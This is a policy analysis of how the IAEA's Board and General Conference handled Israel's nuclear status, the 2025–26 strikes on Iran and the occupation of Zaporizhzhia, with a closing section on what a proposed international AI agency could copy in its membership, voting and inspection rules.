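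The Arab states accepted this argument for a while. They kept the subject off the agenda in 2011 and 2012, hoping to make it easier for Israel to attend the conference, according to Arms Control Association's *Resolution Calling Out Israel Fails*. When the conference did not take place in December 2012, they brought the resolution back, and it lost by 43 to 51 (Davenport, in *IAEA Members Reject Israel Resolution*). They gained nothing by easing the pressure for two years, although they might well have lost votes in those years too.

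Since 2015 the Arab group has kept the item on the agenda without putting a resolution to a vote. Kuwait requested the item again on 25 June 2025, the day after the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran ended. Israel later pointed out in IAEA's *Communication received from the Resident Representative of Israel* (2025) that nobody had submitted a draft resolution in nine years, and asked the group to drop the item. There is no sign of a vote on it in 2025 or 2026. The sponsors presumably decided that an annual debate was better than losing a vote by a wider margin each time.

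### A resolution that nearly everyone accepts

A second resolution, proposed by Egypt, calls for safeguards on all nuclear facilities in the Middle East, not only Israel's. The Conference adopted the first version in 1991. It adopted the latest on 17 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026). The Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk claimed in its headline that the majority was overwhelming.

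In practice the text is mostly about Israel, since the other states in the region have joined the NPT. But many governments that oppose the Arab group's resolution, or abstain on it, can vote for this text because it lets them support universal inspections without accusing anybody.

The resolution has achieved very little. The 1991 version asked the Director General to prepare a model agreement as a step towards the zone, and the IAEA's *Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025) shows that Rafael Grossi was still looking for the common ground needed to write one. In 2000 the Conference asked for a forum where governments from the region could learn from nuclear-weapon-free zones elsewhere. The governments disagreed about its agenda for so long that it did not meet until November 2011, for two days. In September 2025 Grossi told the Board that "long-standing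 and fundamental differences" had again prevented progress.

Most of the diplomacy has moved to New York, where a UN conference on the zone has met without Israel since 2019. The conference's seventh session was due in November 2026.

### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The Board held special sessions on 16 June and on 23 June, the day after the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Neither produced a resolution. Grossi told governments that nobody should attack nuclear facilities under any circumstances. In September he named Israel and the United States as the attackers, but didn't condemn either.

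Iran took the matter to the Conference that month with a draft resolution that "strongly condemned" the attacks and called them a "clear violation of international law". Belarus, China, Nicaragua, Russia and Venezuela co-sponsored it. Iran withdrew the draft late on 18 September, the night before a likely vote, according to EWN's *Iran withdraws draft resolution to ban attacks on nuclear facilities* (2025). Ambassador Reza Najafi said that several members had asked Iran to wait, and that it was deferring the draft to the next year's Conference out of goodwill.

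The United States had lobbied hard against the text. It had raised the possibility of reducing its funding if the Conference adopted the draft and moved to curtail Israel's rights, according to diplomats cited by Israel National News. Iran's deputy nuclear chief, Behrouz Kamalvandi, also accused Washington of threatening the agency's funding, according to TVC News' *Iran pushes UN nuclear watchdog to ban attacks on nuclear sites*. The American envoy, Howard Solomon, dismissed the draft as a "deeply inaccurate picture of recent events", Manila Bulletin reported in *Iran withdraws resolution banning attacks on nuclear sites following US pressure* (2025).

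Iran could have made the United States and its allies vote openly against a ban on attacking nuclear sites. Its withdrawal of the proposal suggests that it was unsure of winning, or feared winning with most states abstaining. Iran also had an incentive to look reasonable, because the E3 were about to restore UN sanctions and it still hoped to prevent this.

### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The Board held a special session on the morning of 2 March, just before its regular meeting. In his prepared statement, Grossi mostly discussed radiation (IAEA, 2026). He said he had no indication so far that any nuclear installation had been hit, but warned that a radioactive release could force people to leave areas as large as major cities. He recalled earlier Conference resolutions stating that armed attacks on nuclear facilities "should never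 take place". He urged "all parties" to show restraint and did not say who had started the war.

Iran's supporters can reasonably call this evasive, especially since Grossi is a candidate for UN Secretary-General and an American veto would block him. But he also listed Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia among the countries under attack, evidently in large part by Iran. An appeal to only one side would have left out part of the danger. In May a drone damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, and the plant needed emergency diesel generators. In June Grossi told the Board that an attack on any facility was "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo", and that the agency had no "double or triple standards" (IAEA (2026)).

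Iran (2026) counts at least 17 waves of attacks on its nuclear facilities between 13 June 2025 and 4 April 2026. Iran's delegation said one strike hit a structure 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor (Iran Daily, *US, Israel to blame for war crimes*). The Board responded in June and September by adopting two more resolutions against Iran. China voted against the second and blamed the American and Israeli strikes for the breakdown in inspections (Global Times, *China opposes US-pushed IAEA resolution on Iran, calls for return to dialogue*, 2026).

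At the September Conference, Iran demanded a "zero-tolerance policy" on attacks, according to Press TV's *Iran calls for ‘zero-tolerance’ policy on attacks against nuclear facilities at IAEA* (2026). The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that Iran also called for the United States to be suspended for violating the Statute. Iraq made the same legal argument in 1981 and 1982, and Iran could add that two wars in nine months look like a more persistent violation than one raid. But the Board would have to recommend suspension first, and nothing suggests that it considered this.

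There is no sign that Iran's deferred draft came to a vote either. Russia's mission in Vienna said that the Conference also failed that week to agree on any of its five traditional resolutions, which set the Secretariat's priorities on subjects such as safeguards, safety and technical cooperation. American pressure therefore can't fully explain why Iran's campaign failed.

### Why 1981 ended differently

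Iraq won a condemnation within five days of the 1981 attack, but neither the Board nor the Conference has condemned the attacks on Iran after two wars. Judging by other attacks on nuclear sites in the Middle East, the 1981 condemnation looks like the exception.

| Attacker | Target | What the agency's governing bodies did |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1981 | Iraq's declared reactor at Osirak | Condemned Israel, cut its assistance and rejected its credentials |
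| Iraq, 1984–88 | Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr | No penalty |
| United States and allies, 1991 | Declared Iraqi reactors near Baghdad | No penalty |
| Israel, 2007 | Syria's undeclared reactor | The Board reported Syria, in 2011 |
| Israel and United States, 2025 | Iran's enrichment plants and other sites | Special Board sessions, but no condemnation |
| Israel and United States, 2026 | Iranian nuclear sites | Special Board session, then a report on Iran to the Security Council |

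The response depends heavily on who attacked. In 1981 Israel acted alone, and the United States joined in condemning it at the Security Council, although it opposed penalties in Vienna. American allies could therefore criticise Israel without accusing Washington of anything. They could hardly do that in 2025, after American aircraft had bombed Fordow.

The Board's membership also made a condemnation unlikely. On 12 June 2025, 19 members voted against Iran, 3 supported it and 11 abstained. If the 3 and the 11 had all backed a text condemning Israel the next week, and the 19 had all opposed it, the text would have lost by 14 to 19. Some of the 19 might have abstained, but the sponsors would still have needed almost all of the 11. The 2026 war made a condemnation harder to pass because Saudi Arabia, then on the Board, was also under attack and had little reason to help Iran.

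Money explains less than Iran suggests, since the United States was also the largest contributor in 1981 and still lost the vote by 51 to 8. But governments now know that it will stop paying, because it did so in 1982. In September 2025 the agency was also close to a serious shortage of cash, so even a delayed payment would have hurt. A threat to withhold a quarter of the budget can work without changing any government's opinion of the attacks, as long as enough governments decide that condemning them isn't worth losing the money.

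The record of the country under attack probably mattered as well. In 1981 inspectors had reported nothing wrong in Iraq, whose secret programme came to light only a decade later. Syria had hidden its reactor, and the Board had just found Iran in breach. A breach doesn't give other states a right to bomb, and the earlier Conference resolutions that Grossi cites make no exception for states in breach. But governments that distrusted Iran found it easier to say nothing about an attack on its nuclear programme.

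### The charge of a double standard

The Arab states, all of which have joined the NPT, complain that members who accept inspections get more scrutiny than the one state in the region that refuses them. Israel admits IAEA inspectors only to a small research facility, according to Naharnet's *Arab Resolution on Israel Defeated Again at IAEA Meeting*. The Board has spent years on traces of uranium in Iran, while Israel's probable arsenal is not on its agenda as a compliance matter. Egypt's governments have also supported a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons for decades, but one meeting after another has failed.

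Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, made a related complaint, accusing Grossi and the agency of double standards for repeatedly criticising attacks on Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant but not condemning the American and Israeli strikes.

Israel replies that it has broken no agreement. It never joined the NPT, so it never promised to forgo nuclear weapons or open all its facilities, and nobody has accused it of violating its limited safeguards agreement. According to The Forward's *U.N. Nuclear Agency Rejects Arab Move To Chide Israel*, Israel says it would join the treaty only after a broader Middle East peace settlement. It calls the agenda item political, and can point out that there is no such item about India or Pakistan, which also have nuclear weapons outside the NPT. In September 2025 Israel (2025) also complained that it was not treated as an equal because it still belonged to no area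 group, which keeps it off the Board.

Israel is legally right about safeguards, and the Board couldn't lawfully find it in non-compliance for staying outside the NPT. But this argument partly supports the Arab states' point, because it means a state that never accepts the rules is safer from the Board than one that accepts and breaks them. The comparison with India and Pakistan is also inexact, because the Security Council specifically asked Israel, in Resolution 487, to put its facilities under safeguards, and Israel has not done so in 45 years.

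Israel's reply also doesn't cover the attacks, because whether it belongs to the NPT has no bearing on whether it may bomb inspected sites in an NPT state. Israel defends the 2025 strikes as necessary for its survival, much as it defended the raid on Osirak. In 1981 the Board and most of the Conference, including governments that opposed suspending Israel, rejected that defence. Neither body has accepted it since, but they have adopted nothing on the strikes against Iran and so have avoided deciding whether it justifies them.

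## How the Board and Director General acted over the Zaporizhzhia plant

Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, on 4 March 2022. Russia has kept the plant, whereas the countries that bombed nuclear sites in the Middle East did not stay to run them. Russia still has its designated seat on the Board, so it votes on resolutions about the plant.

The plant's six reactors no longer produce electricity, but they still need it, as Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026) explains. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat long after a reactor shuts down, so pumps must keep cool water moving past it. If the outside supply fails, diesel generators run the pumps. If the generators fail too, the water can eventually boil away and the fuel can melt. The fuel has cooled a good deal since 2022, so the staff would now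 have more time to prevent this.

The Board condemned Russia and told it to leave the plant. Meanwhile, Director General Rafael Grossi negotiated with Russia and Ukraine to keep the plant safe during the occupation.

### What governments demanded of Russia

Poland and Canada asked for an emergency Board meeting on 26 February 2022, two days after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Board adopted their draft resolution on 3 March, according to the Government of Poland's *The IAEA Board of Governors in Vienna adopted a resolution* (2022). Russian troops already held the closed Chernobyl plant. The resolution deplored such seizures and called on Russia to let Ukraine control all its nuclear facilities. That night Russian forces attacked the Zaporizhzhia plant, and they controlled it by morning.

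| Date | Body | Main demand or statement | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Board | Let Ukraine control its nuclear facilities | 26 | 2 | 5 |
| September 2022 | Board | Cease all actions against and at the plant | 26 | 2 | 7 |
| November 2022 | Board | Withdraw from the plant immediately | 24 | 2 | 7 |
| September 2023 | Conference | Withdraw and return the plant | 69 | 6 | 33 |
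| March 2024 | Board | Withdraw and return the plant | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| September 2024 | Conference | Withdraw and return the plant | 65 | – | – |
| September 2025 | Conference | Withdraw and return the plant | 62 | 7 | 46 |
| March 2026 | Board | Attacks on the power grid threaten nuclear safety | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| September 2026 | Conference | Withdraw and return the plant | 63 | – | – |

The table lists five of the Board's seven resolutions on Ukraine up to March 2026. The total of seven comes from Kryzhnyi (2026), *US joins Russia in opposing condemnation of attacks on Ukraine's energy sector*. The September 2024 figure comes from 112.ua's *IAEA demands de-occupation of ZNPP and its return under Ukraine's control*, which says that 52 members co-authored the text. Trotsenko (2026), *63 країни закликали вивести персонал РФ із ЗАЕС*, reports that Ukraine's foreign minister announced the 63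 votes in September 2026.

In a November 2022 resolution, the Board expressed "grave concern" that Russia had ignored its earlier calls, according to Cyprus Mail's *UN nuclear watchdog board again urges Russia to end actions* (2022). Russia ignored that resolution too. The Board can't order a state to leave a nuclear plant, and Russia could veto any attempt by the Security Council to do so.

### Why more governments abstain

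The Board had the same 35 members in March and September 2022, so the two votes can be compared. In March, India, Pakistan, Senegal, South Africa and Vietnam abstained, while Mexico and Burundi were absent, according to Deccan Herald's *IAEA board deplores Russian invasion of Ukraine, only two votes against* (2022). World Nuclear News' *IAEA board calls for Russia to hand over control of Zaporizhzhia* reports that in September the same five abstained, along with Burundi and Egypt. Egypt must therefore have switched from yes to abstaining, and Mexico must have voted yes. Egypt had a reason to be careful, because Russia's state nuclear company had begun building Egypt's first nuclear power plant that July.

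Later changes are harder to trace because some of the Board's members change every year. The length of the war probably matters too. Governments that voted yes in March 2022 were reacting to an invasion a week old. By 2024 many governments had settled into not taking sides, and they had to choose again with each new resolution.

Russia's ambassador, Mikhail Ulyanov, said that more than a third of participants had abstained in the 2025 Conference vote, which had not happened before. He took this to mean that many countries had reconsidered, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA urges Russia to withdraw from Zaporizhia*. By his figures, abstentions rose from 31 per cent of participants in 2023 to 40 per cent in 2025. But yes votes fell by only seven while abstentions rose by thirteen, and seven more states took part. A good part of the increase may therefore have come from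 governments that did not vote in 2023.

The United States did reconsider. It abstained in the Conference in 2025, as did Hungary, and in March 2026 it voted against a Board resolution on Ukraine for the first time. The sponsors had softened that text, according to Internazionale's *US opposes IAEA board resolution condemning attacks on Ukraine’s power grid* (2026), but Brazil, Egypt, Morocco and Saudi Arabia still abstained. The American switch gave Russia diplomatic cover, but the resolution passed with 20 yes votes, as many as the stronger resolution of March 2024 had received with American support.

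After the September 2022 vote, Russia's mission said that "the majority of humanity refused to support it". This was true by population of the Board's member states, mainly because China voted no and India abstained. Russia's foreign ministry made a similar point in September 2026, saying that most delegations had either declined to support the Conference's resolution or not voted, as *Parlamentskaya Gazeta*'s *В МИД назвали резолюцию Генконференции МАГАТЭ по Украине юридически ничтожной* (2026) reports. The 63 yes votes are a minority of the roughly 180 members, but Russia had even less support by this count, since only six other governments voted no with it in 2025.

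### The seven pillars

Grossi set out his own approach at the Board's emergency meeting of March 2022. He listed seven conditions that every nuclear site needs in wartime, which he calls the **seven pillars** of nuclear safety and security:

1. The reactors, fuel pools and waste stores stay physically intact.
2. All safety and security equipment works at all times.
3. The staff can do their jobs and make decisions free of undue pressure.
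4. The site has a secure power supply from the grid.
5. Supplies and transport can reach the site without interruption.
6. Radiation monitoring and emergency arrangements work.
7. The site can communicate reliably with its regulator and others.

The pillars restate ordinary safety requirements and mention neither Russia nor Ukraine, so Grossi can report that a site fails to meet them without saying who is at fault. In September 2025 he told the Board that six of the seven pillars were compromised at Zaporizhzhia. Three were compromised at Chernobyl, where a drone had hit the shelter over the destroyed reactor that February.

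He has since used the same list elsewhere. According to the IAEA, he said in June 2026 that the drone strike on the Barakah plant had undermined several of the pillars, and he asked all sides in the Iran war to respect them. The list has become a general standard for nuclear sites in war, although the Board never voted to make it one.

### How staff came to stay at the plant

Shelling at the plant grew worse in the summer of 2022. Ukraine had at first opposed an IAEA visit because it feared a visit would make the occupation look legitimate, and Russia wanted the visitors to come through territory it controlled. Both eventually gave way, and Grossi crossed the front line from the Ukrainian side on 1 September. He left some of his staff at the plant when he returned.

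Agency staff have been at the plant ever since, and the agency later stationed teams at Ukraine's other nuclear plants and at Chernobyl. By September 2025 it had sent 217 missions involving 176 people. Donors pay for much of this work. Thirty countries and the European Union had provided more than €19.4 million in equipment and supplies, and Grossi said the programme needed about €22 million more to continue through 2026.

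Grossi first tried to get both sides to accept a protection zone around the plant. He spoke to both presidents but failed, so he asked for something less formal. On 30 May 2023 he took **five principles** to the Security Council:

1. Nobody should attack the plant or attack anyone from it.
2. Nobody should use it to store heavy weapons, such as rocket launchers and tanks, or as a base for troops who could attack from it.
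3. Nobody should put its outside power supply at risk.
4. Everyone should protect its essential equipment from attack and sabotage.
5. Nobody should do anything that undermines these principles.

The second principle applies almost entirely to Russia, since Ukraine has no troops at the plant, but it doesn't name Russia. The principles also don't mention who owns the plant, which made them easier for Russia to accept and less satisfying for Ukraine. The Security Council did not vote on them, and neither government signed them.

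### One repair, from outage to reconnection

Ten power lines served the plant before the war, but by August 2026 only one still worked, the 330-kilovolt Ferosplavna-1. The events that followed its failure show what the agency can do. World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026) covers most of them.

1. On 20 August, fighting north of the Dnipro River cut the line. The plant's diesel generators took over.
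2. The agency negotiated with Russia and Ukraine for a local ceasefire, its seventh of the war. The plant's fuel was running down in the meantime.
3. The ceasefire began on 5 September. Even then, disputes between Russian and Ukrainian authorities might have kept the power off after the repair, according to The Straits Times' *Brokered ceasefire comes into effect for repairs at Ukraine’s occupied nuclear plant* (2026).
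4. Crews cleared mines and Ukrainian technicians repaired the line over three days, while agency staff monitored the work.
5. On 7 September the plant reconnected to the grid, 18 days after the line failed, and the operators put the generators back on standby.

The ceasefire took sixteen days to arrange and the repair took three. Grossi told the Board on the day of reconnection that both sides had "engaged constructively", according to World Nuclear News' *Local ceasefire in place for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). Both had good reason to, since Russia had people at the plant and Ukraine would have had to live with the contamination from an accident. But neither would readily have trusted the other's promise to hold fire, so it helped that the agency could talk to both and watch the work.

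These ceasefires protect repair crews for a few days but don't protect the line afterwards. *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that Ferosplavna-1 failed again on 25 November and that the agency was soon trying to arrange a ninth ceasefire. The failure left the plant dependent on its generators for the 28th time in the war. The tenth time was in September 2025, shortly before the agency arranged the first of these ceasefires, so outages have become much more frequent.

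In November, the plant saved diesel by turning off its heating and running two generators instead of four. It also stopped most of its pumps and planned to restart them occasionally to keep the water temperature within safe limits. The agency estimated that the diesel would last more than ten days.

A second power line would help the plant a great deal. In June 2026, after months of ceasefire talks, crews repaired the main 750-kilovolt line, but the plant couldn't use it because a substation 100 kilometres away was damaged (World Nuclear News, *Substation damage delaying operation of repaired Zaporizhzhia power line, says IAEA*, 2026). By late November the agency was still asking the two sides to allow repairs to the line and the substation.

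### What the staff at the plant can't do

The agency's staff give governments an account of the plant that comes from neither army. In July 2023, Ukraine said that Russia had put explosives on the roofs of two reactor buildings. The agency's experts reached the roofs about a month later and found none. Their visit settled the question, but a month is a long time to wait for an inspection if someone really has mined a reactor.

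Russia decides where IAEA staff may go at the plant. Its foreign ministry said in 2025 that there was no IAEA "mission" there, only a group of staff whom Russia had invited. It said they could see the places "where the Russian side considers it possible and useful to invite them". The General Conference had asked for unrestricted access that same month, and Russia called the request unacceptable. In November 2024, more than two years after his staff first arrived, Grossi was still telling the Board that it was important for them to get "timely and appropriate access".

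Getting staff in and out is difficult too. A drone hit one of the agency's cars during a rotation in December 2024, and each side blamed the other. The next rotation ran weeks late. In March 2025 the replacements entered through Russian-held territory for the first time, and Ukraine protested that this violated its sovereignty.

The agency's presence also couldn't protect the plant's Ukrainian workers, although the third pillar requires that staff be able to work free of undue pressure. In September 2026, 49 countries and the European Union called for the release of detained workers. Ukraine's foreign minister named three, one of them held since 2022, and said they had been tortured.

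There has been no serious release of radiation. The agency deserves some credit, especially for the repairs, though nobody can say what would have happened if Grossi's staff had stayed away. The plant's workers also deserve credit, and it has helped that all six reactors have been shut down for years.

### Should Grossi have named those responsible?

Ukraine and some nuclear experts complain that the agency won't say who is to blame. Its updates refer to "military activity", and Grossi usually appeals to "both sides". When drones struck one reactor's dome in April 2024, the agency confirmed the hit but didn't say who had sent them. Alexander Nikitin's phrase "practical non-intervention" is a milder version of the same criticism.

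The agency has two answers. The first is that its staff are nuclear engineers and inspectors, who can describe a crater but often can't prove who fired the shell. The second is that they can stay only as long as Russia lets them in and Ukraine cooperates. Grossi made the second point politely in September 2025, when he thanked those who, "despite their differing positions", had understood the value of letting the agency carry out its mission.

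The first answer works for individual attacks, because both governments make claims about them that are hard to check. Analysts at McKenzie Intelligence Services, a private company, found no evidence for some of Russia's claims about Ukrainian attacks in 2026, but proving Ukraine's account would be harder. The first answer doesn't work for the occupation itself, because nobody disputes whose soldiers are at the plant. Grossi has taken a position on this at least once. In October 2022, the day after President Vladimir Putin signed a decree taking over the plant, he said in Kyiv that it was a Ukrainian facility.

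The second answer is plausible but has never really been tested. Russia has let the agency's staff stay at the plant through six resolutions from the Board and four from the Conference, so their condemnation doesn't automatically end access. But Russia distinguishes between the governments and the Director General. In March 2024 it accused the Board of exceeding its powers and, the same week, thanked Grossi for his efforts, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA governors resolution on Zaporizhzhia criticised by Russia*. It might be less patient if he condemned it too.

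This split has helped the agency. The Board and the General Conference say that Russia should leave the plant, so Grossi doesn't have to, and he can go on arranging repairs. The main drawback is that the one person at the agency Russia listens to has put little pressure on it. His restraint has also achieved less than it should have, because Russia still limits where his staff can go.

### Russia's charge of bias, and who owns the plant

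Russia also wants the agency to name the attacker, which it says is Ukraine. It accuses Western governments of using a technical agency for political ends. In September 2026 its foreign ministry said that the Conference's resolution was legally void and went far beyond the Statute, and that Russia would not carry out any of it.

This complaint is weak against Grossi, whose updates on attacks don't blame Russia either. It is somewhat stronger against the Board, because the Statute doesn't give the agency authority to rule on borders, and governments plainly used some of these resolutions to condemn the invasion as a whole.

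The agency can't avoid the question of ownership, because inspections depend on it. The plant's nuclear material comes under Ukraine's comprehensive safeguards agreement. If the agency accepted that the plant was Russian, Russia, as a nuclear-weapon state, could choose whether to offer it for inspection. One reason the 2025 resolution asked Russia to return the plant was so that inspectors could verify its material under Ukraine's agreement.

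Russia treats control of the plant as settled. Putin's decree of 5 October 2022 put it under Russia's nuclear utility. In 2025 the Russian-appointed director, Yuriy Chernichuk, said that the plant's integration into Russia was in "the final stage" and that every worker had a job and a certificate under Russian law. This is why Ukraine was angry when the Director General appointed Alexey Ferapontov as his deputy. Ukraine accuses Ferapontov of helping to legitimise the occupation, according to UNN's *Глава МАГАТЕ призначив росіянина своїм заступником попри протести України* (2026).

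Peace negotiators have proposed sharing the plant or its electricity. An American plan that leaked in November 2025 would have restarted the plant under IAEA supervision and split its electricity equally between Russia and Ukraine. In December, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that the United States now wanted to run the plant jointly with Ukraine and Russia, and that he had proposed a joint company with the United States alone. Russia still held the plant a year later.

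Restarting the plant would be hard under any owner. Grossi has insisted since at least 2024 that no reactor should restart while the plant's safety is in jeopardy. The destruction of the Kakhovka dam in 2023 drained the reservoir that supplied its cooling water. By September 2025 the cooling pond had fallen to 13.4 metres, and the cooling systems fail below 12 metres. An agency that agreed to supervise a restart would have to tell the new operators, and the governments behind the deal, when it thought the plant was too dangerous to run.

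## What an AI agency's governing bodies could copy or avoid

People who want an "IAEA for AI" are usually thinking of the IAEA's inspectors. Few explain who would sit on the new agency's board, how the board would vote or who would pay, even though governments have argued about these questions at the IAEA since 1956.

### From broad models to draft rules

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho and colleagues, 2023) sets out four models: a commission to build expert consensus, an organisation to set safety standards and possibly monitor compliance, a body to share access to advanced AI, and a joint safety research project. The same year, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify countries. Governments would regulate their own companies, and the organisation would check whether they did so adequately, much as the UN's civil aviation agency checks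 how governments oversee air safety.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers an agency that monitors companies and their computing clusters directly. The agency would also share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology. A companion treaty would let only countries that met the agency's standards import the most advanced AI chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) mentions Robinson's proposal for an agency that the UN would convene and the United States and China would negotiate by 2028.

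The most detailed rules come from a full draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run (the computation that creates a model) of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues write that the council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the resemblance is slight, because the Board has 35 members and no vetoes.

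China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) already has a founding agreement. Twenty-nine states signed up on 16 July 2026, and eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. WAICO's functions are cooperation, training and common standards for civilian AI, and don't include inspections, according to the international law professor Magliveras (2026).

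| Choice | IAEA | Scher and colleagues' draft | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits | 35 states, some designated and some elected | The United States and China at first | All members |
| Majority | Simple for most questions, two-thirds for a few | Consensus, with a veto for each | Consensus, then two-thirds |
| Chief executive | Board by two-thirds, then the Conference | Both council members, for at most two terms | Not settled when the agreement was signed |
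| Who pays | All members, mostly by national income | Council members only | All members by class, plus approved gifts |
| New inspection methods | Board, but each state must accept new duties | Technical staff, subject to either veto | No inspections |
| Violators | Board reports them to the Security Council | Sanctions, then disruption of their AI work | – |

### What Washington and Beijing have said

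Neither the United States nor China appears to have offered to let foreign inspectors into its AI companies. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a 40-member scientific panel on AI. China voted yes, and the United States and Paraguay voted no, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States opposed the panel even though its only job is to write reports.

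In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States, China and the United Kingdom declined to sign, according to Mills (*UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, 2026). That month, Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China (EconoTimes, *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, 2026, citing the Financial Times).

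China prefers universal bodies. President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). OpenAI would instead have the United States lead a global body with China as a member (The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026)). The Chinese and US governments disagree about the forum as well as the rules, and for now an inspecting agency with both of them on its Board is hypothetical.

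### Who sits by right

The IAEA's "most advanced" rule selects the ten leading states worldwide, then one from each area not represented among them. Applying it to AI requires a measure of advancement. Stanford's *AI Index* counts notable new models by country, and the TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest publicly reported supercomputers. The results below cover recent years and use the IAEA's eight areas.

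| Indicator | World leaders | Areas still to fill | Designated seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2023 | United States 61, China 15, France 8, Germany 5, Canada 4, Israel 4, United Kingdom 4, Singapore 3, United Arab Emirates 3, Egypt 2 | Latin America, Eastern Europe | 12 |
| Notable models, 2024 | United States 40, China 15, France 3, and Canada, Israel, Saudi Arabia and South Korea with 1 each | Depends on the other three leaders | 11 to 14 |
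| Supercomputers, mid-2025 | United States, China, Germany, Japan, France, Italy, South Korea, United Kingdom, and two from a close group including Canada, the Netherlands and Brazil | Africa, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and probably Latin America | 14 or 15 |

Only the United States, China and France are certain to be on all three lists. Five of the top ten countries in 2023 had dropped out a year later, and the 2024 count includes fewer than ten countries. The 2023 list includes Egypt but not Japan. With 22 elected seats, the Board would have 34 members using the first indicator and 36 or 37 using the last.

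The rule also treats very unequal states alike. The United States and China produced 55 of the 62 models counted for 2024, yet South Korea, with one model, would have the same right to a seat. The choice of indicator would also settle some old disputes unintentionally. For example, Israel has no area group, but the ten leading states don't need one, so Israel would have a right to a seat on the AI Board if governments ranked states by number of models.

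Governments can also influence the data. China has largely stopped reporting its newest supercomputers to the TOP500, and the list leaves out most of the clusters that AI companies own. If advancement included supplying materials, as it does at the IAEA, the obvious equivalents would be chips and the machines that make them. The Netherlands would then have a strong claim to a seat, and so would Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but which China would never accept as a member. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement with the IAEA, under which it accepts inspections without being a member.

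An AI agency clearly can't do without the United States and China. Naming its essential members in the treaty, as Scher and colleagues do, avoids choosing them each year by formula, which invites rotation deals like the one that seems to exist among Belgium, the Netherlands and Italy. But a named state is hard to remove if its importance declines. WAICO's council of all members is the fairest option on paper. The UN's advisory body on AI found that 118 of 193 states had no part in any of seven leading AI initiatives, according to Mills, and those states would have little reason to obey an agency controlled by two countries.

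*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares fifteen AI institutions and agreements and finds that several Western-led ones admit only states that share certain values. An agency meant to check rival states can't use that test, because it would exclude them.

The IAEA's record supports combining a few guaranteed seats with elected ones, since that mix has kept Washington and Moscow on one Board for most of seventy years. It also supports leaving the number of seats out of the treaty, because the enlargement adopted in 1999 still lacks the ratifications it needs. We can only guess whether the same mix would attract Beijing and Washington to an AI agency.

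### What majority decides

If an AI agency had a 35-seat Board with the same balance as the IAEA's 2026–27 Board, the United States would have fifteen allies and close partners on it, China would have Russia, and seventeen Latin American, African and other Asian states would belong to neither camp.

Suppose the United States proposes that China let inspectors into a data centre where it suspects a secret training run. The American side casts sixteen yes votes and China's side casts two no votes. If the other seventeen members split roughly as in recent IAEA votes on Iran, with four voting yes, three voting no and ten abstaining, the motion passes by 20 to 5. For China to win a similar motion against an American company, at least fifteen of those seventeen would have to vote with it and the rest abstain.

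A two-thirds rule wouldn't help China much here, since 20 to 5 is 80 per cent of the votes cast. China would need eleven no votes to block the motion against the 20 in favour. The United States could also be outvoted, as it was by its own allies at the IAEA in March 2026. But China would see from the vote counts that it was more likely to be accused than to accuse others, and it could refuse to join, or join and keep the inspectors out.

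Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the council approves such "challenge" inspections and every positive decision needs consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block an inspection of itself. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each government use its own intelligence to verify the other's compliance, and by requiring American and Chinese inspectors at medium-sized training runs anywhere. Still, a veto is most harmful when an agency needs to act fastest, as it would with a challenge inspection.

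The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule for this one decision. When one party demands a challenge inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. On a 35-seat Board, blocking an inspection would take 27 votes, which neither camp could find. The United States, China and Russia all accepted this rule in the 1990s, so great powers wouldn't necessarily reject it. But no state requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows whether a powerful state would comply.

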